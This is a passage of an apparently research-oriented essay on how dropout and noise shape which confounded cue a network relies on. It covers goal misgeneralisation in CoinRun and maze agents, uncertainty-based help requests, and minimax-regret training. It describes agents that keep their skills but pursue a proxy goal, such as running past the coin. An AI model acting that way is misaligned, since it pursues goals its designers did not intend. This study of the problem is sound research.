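Without dropout, λ is 0 and the solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so the model ignores B. At a drop rate of 0.5, λ is 1, a is 1.19/3.19, or about 0.37, and b is 0.9/3.19, or about 0.28. The output has a magnitude of about 0.66 when the cues agree. When they conflict, the magnitude is about 0.09, with the sign A indicates, so the model still classifies every training example correctly, but the conflicting ones only by a small margin. If A disappears, this model is right 95% of the time, while the model trained without dropout can only guess.

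As long as each cue occupies one feature, A wins every conflict at any drop rate. That changes if B appears in the input twice. Let b now be the contribution of each copy. At a drop rate of 0.5 the equations become

2a + 1.8b = 1 and 0.9a + 3b = 0.9,

which give a = 0.32 and b = 0.21. The two copies of B together contribute 0.41. In a conflict the model now follows B, which is the wrong cue, and it misclassifies the 5% of training examples on which B is wrong. Ordinary least squares would get all of them right.

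The reversal happens only with fairly strong dropout and a fairly good second cue. When B is right 95% of the time, the network still follows A at drop rates below about 32%. At a drop rate of 50%, it follows two copies of B over A only if B is right more than about 91% of the time. Real data can contain far more than two copies of a cue. In a picture, a background colour can occupy thousands of pixels and a small object only a handful, so dropout on individual pixels could easily favour the background colour even when it is the less reliable cue.

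### Differences between training runs

Hedging makes the outputs of separate training runs more alike, though not necessarily their decisions. Suppose the two cues are equally reliable, and the difference between their contributions varies across runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 because of the random starting weights. Without noise, each run keeps its initial difference, so the output on a red square also has a standard deviation of 0.5. With input dropout at 0.5, a learning rate of 0.01 and one image per step, the initial difference fades and only the jitter from dropout remains. An approximate calculation puts the standard deviation of that jitter at about 0.05.

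The runs' outputs on a red square are now ten times closer together, but they are centred on zero. Half of the runs still classify the red square with the red triangles, and the other half classify it with the blue squares. A run's classification could also change if training stopped a few hundred steps later.

Unequal reliability helps only if the margin is larger than the jitter. In the example with single copies of A and B, the margin is 0.09 and the jitter at the same learning rate has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Roughly 9% of runs would therefore follow B when the cues conflict, even though the minimum of the objective favours A. A learning rate ten times lower makes this very rare.

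Models that commit to one cue can be far more consistent across runs. If one cue is much easier to learn, every run may come to rely on it, as the networks of Scimeca and colleagues did with colour. All the runs then give the same answer when the cues conflict, and all are wrong if that cue is the misleading one, so agreement between runs is not evidence that they use the right cue.

Training runs differ most when neither cue is easier to learn. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives a clear example. Reinforcement learning trains a model, called an agent, by rewarding it for reaching some result. In this study, agents learned to find a yellow line in a small maze. Digital images store yellow as red plus green, so the line appeared in both the red and green channels of the agent's three colour channels. On a black background,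 these two channels were confounded cues for the line's position.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, then placed a red line and a green line in the same maze. About as many agents favoured red as favoured green. Many had no strong preference, which the researchers take as a sign that these agents had learned to use both channels.

Some outcomes were much rarer. Another 512 agents were trained to find a white line, which appears in all three color channels. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A study with five or ten seeds would probably have missed this outcome.

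### Confidence when a cue is missing

*Gradient Starvation* used coloured digits to measure which cues a network used and how confident it was. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and each digit was coloured red or green. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label on 90% of examples in one part of the training data and on 80% in the other. It matched on only 10% of test examples, so the relationship between colour and label was nearly reversed.

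A network with ordinary training got 23.9% of the test images right, compared with 67.2% for a network trained with the paper's penalty on confident outputs. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so both were still following colour despite the gap in their test scores.

The two networks differed in the confidence of their predictions on the images without digits. Average entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero for a completely certain prediction, was 0.00 for the ordinary network and 0.41 for the penalised one. The penalised network still used colour, but weakly enough for a digit's shape to override it when a digit was present.

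A third network, trained with invariant risk minimisation, scored almost the same as the penalised network on the main test (67.1%, against 68.4% in that comparison). But it scored 49.6% on colour alone, so it had learned to ignore colour. Removing the digits therefore distinguished the network that used both cues from the one that ignored colour, which accuracy under conflict could not do.

This is evidence about a penalty on outputs, not about dropout, and the cues sometimes disagreed even in training. The researchers also chose the training settings by performance on the test data, where colour was reversed. The penalised network classified only 70.0% of its training examples correctly, while colour alone would have given about 85%, so accuracy on similar data would have given a designer little reason to choose that network. The researchers do note that the best time to switch on the penalty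 was when ordinary overfitting began, which a designer could detect without the test data.

In the linear model, too, low confidence can act as a warning. The hedging model's output is 2/3 on every normal image, 1/3 when a cue is missing and 0 in a conflict, so an alarm for any output smaller than 1/2 would catch both problems. The colour model's output is 1/2 in size whether shape agrees, disagrees or is absent, so it triggers the alarm only when colour itself is missing. The model with two copies of B gives the wrong answer in a conflict, but its output is then 0.10 instead of the usual 0.73.

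The logistic loss makes this warning less dependable. Once the weights are large, the dropout loss is nearly the same for contributions of (10, 10) and (12, 8). With (12, 8), conflicting cues give a score of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. That score is still far below the usual 20, so a designer would need to compare raw scores, not probabilities, to detect the conflict. Zhang and Bottou cite earlier findings that dropout networks and ensembles with similar error rates can differ sharply in how well they estimate their own uncertainty.

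### A coin at the end of the level

For an agent, the confounded cues can be two possible goals. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts on the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin, which is always on the far right. Only the coin earns a reward, but "get the coin" and "go to the far right" lead to the same actions in every training level.

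In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designer did not intend.

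The agents' behaviour looks much more like committing to one cue than hedging between the two. A misplaced coin often lies on the way to the right-hand end, so an agent with even a modest tendency to go for coins could have picked it up in passing. The agents did collect the coin a little more often than a simulated agent that could not see it, which could reflect a weak use of the coin. But *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, found a similar advantage of 3.63% in its own standard agent and suggests that the agent may have become better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

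Different parts of one agent can also rely on different cues. The agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and they did not discernibly change when a coin was present. Langosco and colleagues then let the character pass through that wall. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it kept moving right, away from the place the critic rated highest. So the actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

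In a second game, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they went to the gem 89% of the time. This suggests a preference for colour over shape, but many agents chose the line instead when Ramanauskas and Şimşek made it green in their simplified version. Apparently an agent that had learned to look for green would accept either object, since yellow also contains green. They also found that shrinking the original game's images for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time, so the 89% may partly reflect what the agents could see.

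Adding a few training levels where the two goals differ does far more to make agents pursue the coin than improving their skill at the game. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, their agents went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

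### Has anyone varied the noise?

Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with dropout at rates from 0 to 0.25. On a fixed set of 500 training levels, dropout narrowed the gap between familiar and new levels, and a rate of 0.1 worked best. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped more. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) tested further versions of dropout on the same game. But in this standard form of CoinRun, the coin is at the far right in the test levels too, so an agent that ignores coins and runs right gets the full reward. These studies measured how well the agents played, and could not show which goal the agents had learned.

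The studies that moved the coin varied the training levels instead. Langosco and colleagues list their training settings in detail, and dropout is not among them. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) is the closest other case. It used hidden-unit dropout at one rate, 0.5, as a baseline for models that copy an expert's play in confounded Atari games. Those models do not pursue a reward, so the comparison does not test whether they follow an intended goal or a proxy. None of these experiments shows whether dropout changes what a CoinRun agent does when the coin moves.

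Input dropout might not help much here. The coin covers few pixels, while the layout of the level and the wall at its end cover many, so the larger cue would survive dropout more often, like the cue with two copies. Cobbe and colleagues also tried covering random rectangles of the image with random colours. A rectangle could sometimes hide the whole coin, but the agent could still earn its reward by running right, which would train it to do without the coin. To be useful, dropout would have to leave the coin visible and hide everything else that reveals where the right-hand end is. That seems hardly possible, because an agent can move right without seeing anything.

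Random actions don't separate the goals either. They put the character in unfamiliar positions, but the coin is still at the end of the level, so the best action from each new position is the same for both goals.

### Choosing one action

A linear model can output the average of two answers, but an agent at a fork in a maze has to go left or right, even if there is a goal in each direction. A network that gives weight to both goals could therefore behave in several ways, depending on how it turns those weights into actions.

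If an agent always takes the action with the highest score, a tiny advantage for one goal determines which goal it pursues. An agent that weights the coin 51 to 49 over the other goal would behave exactly like one that pursues only the coin.

Many agents instead choose actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. Repeated choices can then magnify a weak preference. For example, an agent might start in a corridor with cheese ten steps to its left and its other goal ten steps to its right. At each step, it moves towards the cheese with probability 60% and otherwise moves away. It reaches the cheese first about 98% of the time, but takes about 48 steps on average instead of ten. With an even preference, it reaches each end first half the time, after an average of 100 steps. An agent whose network contains a mixture of goals therefore wanders before fully achieving one of them.

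The agent may also follow different goals in different places. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

The network's choices were partly predictable. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner divided. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to reach the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even after allowing for the number of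 steps needed to reach it.

Eleven of the 128 channels in a middle layer of the network tracked the cheese's position. Replacing their activity with activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the network's most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. So this network used both cues, although a test on a few mazes could have suggested that it used only the cheese or only the corner.

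Agents' choices can still be orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents had a later training stage with a second object as the goal. Brown and Young then tested every agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs.

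A simpler model also fitted the data well. It adds separate values for an object's colour and shape, and the agent's chance of choosing that object depends on how the total compares with the alternative's. By this account the agents hedge, but only in how often they choose each object, because each agent still goes to one object at a time. Shape generally counted for more than colour.

If all values start at zero and the features do not interfere with one another, each feature's learned value in the model is proportional to the square of a number representing the feature's salience. The scales s₁ and s₂ follow the same rule in the linear model trained without noise. Brown and Young also found that a feature the agent already valued held back the learning of a new one that appeared with it, which they compare to gradient starvation. They trained each agent with only one seed, so their data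 can't show how much an individual agent's preferences depend on luck.

### Low confidence as a warning for agents

If an agent gave weight to both the coin and the right-hand end, it should become less certain which action to take when a misplaced coin came into view. A designer could use that uncertainty as a signal to stop the agent or call for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested such a scheme with an ordinary CoinRun agent. Whenever a measure of the agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold, a second agent, trained with coins in random places, chose the next action.

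Help improved the results, but it came at the wrong time. The agent seldom became uncertain when it met the misplaced coin, and mostly did so after running past it and reaching the far wall. Asking for help at random moments worked significantly better than using any of the five measures based on the agent's action probabilities to decide when to ask.

The likely reason is that the agent had hardly learned to detect the coin. Trinh and colleagues trained two further networks to decide when to request help, this time on levels with misplaced coins. One received the game's image and requested help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when there was none. The other received only the agent's internal representation. It requested help 6.1% of the time with a coin visible and 13.4% without one, and tended to do so near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude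 that the agent's representation probably did not include the coin.

A model that relies on one cue behaves this way when only the cue it ignores has changed. Low confidence is a useful warning only if the network represents both cues and lets both affect its actions. The maze network of Mini and colleagues represented both cues, but nobody in these studies trained an agent to hedge between cues and then checked whether its uncertainty rose when they disagreed.

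### Hedging and the intended goal

Even an agent that relied equally on both cues would not have learned what its designer wanted. Two designers could use the same CoinRun levels, one wanting the agent to get the coin and the other wanting it to run to the right-hand end. Both would reward the same behaviour on every training level, so with the same seed and noise they would end up with the same agent. Once the coin is no longer at the right-hand end, that agent cannot fully satisfy both designers. Dropout, weight noise and label noise don't depend on which designer is training the agent, so they can favour the intended goal only by accident.

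Something else has to supply that information. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, look for it in rare training levels where the two goals differ. Suppose total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and training stops at any policy whose average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible. If the goals differ in no more than 2% of levels, a policy that always pursues the wrong one loses at most 0.02 on average, so training can stop at it. They prove that this kind of near-optimal training permits goal misgeneralisation. Misgeneralisation is not inevitable, however, and making the goals differ in 2% of levels helped a great deal in the experiment by Langosco and colleagues.

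Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a second program to search for levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, then train the agent on those levels. If the agent neglects the true goal, the program finds levels that expose this, even if they were originally rare. They prove that a policy close to the best under this objective cannot misgeneralise within the available levels. Their practical versions were more robust than standard training but sometimes failed. The method requires some levels in which the goals differ, and a reward that is correct in those levels. If the coin is at the right-hand end in every available level, both policies score perfectly, so the search cannot find a level that distinguishes them.

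The method in *CoinRun* uses less information. Its agent kept learning in levels with misplaced coins but received no reward information there, and the paper reports that it generalised to the correct goal. An agent can learn from levels without rewards that two goals differ, but not which one the designer meant, so the method must include some further assumption that favours the coin.
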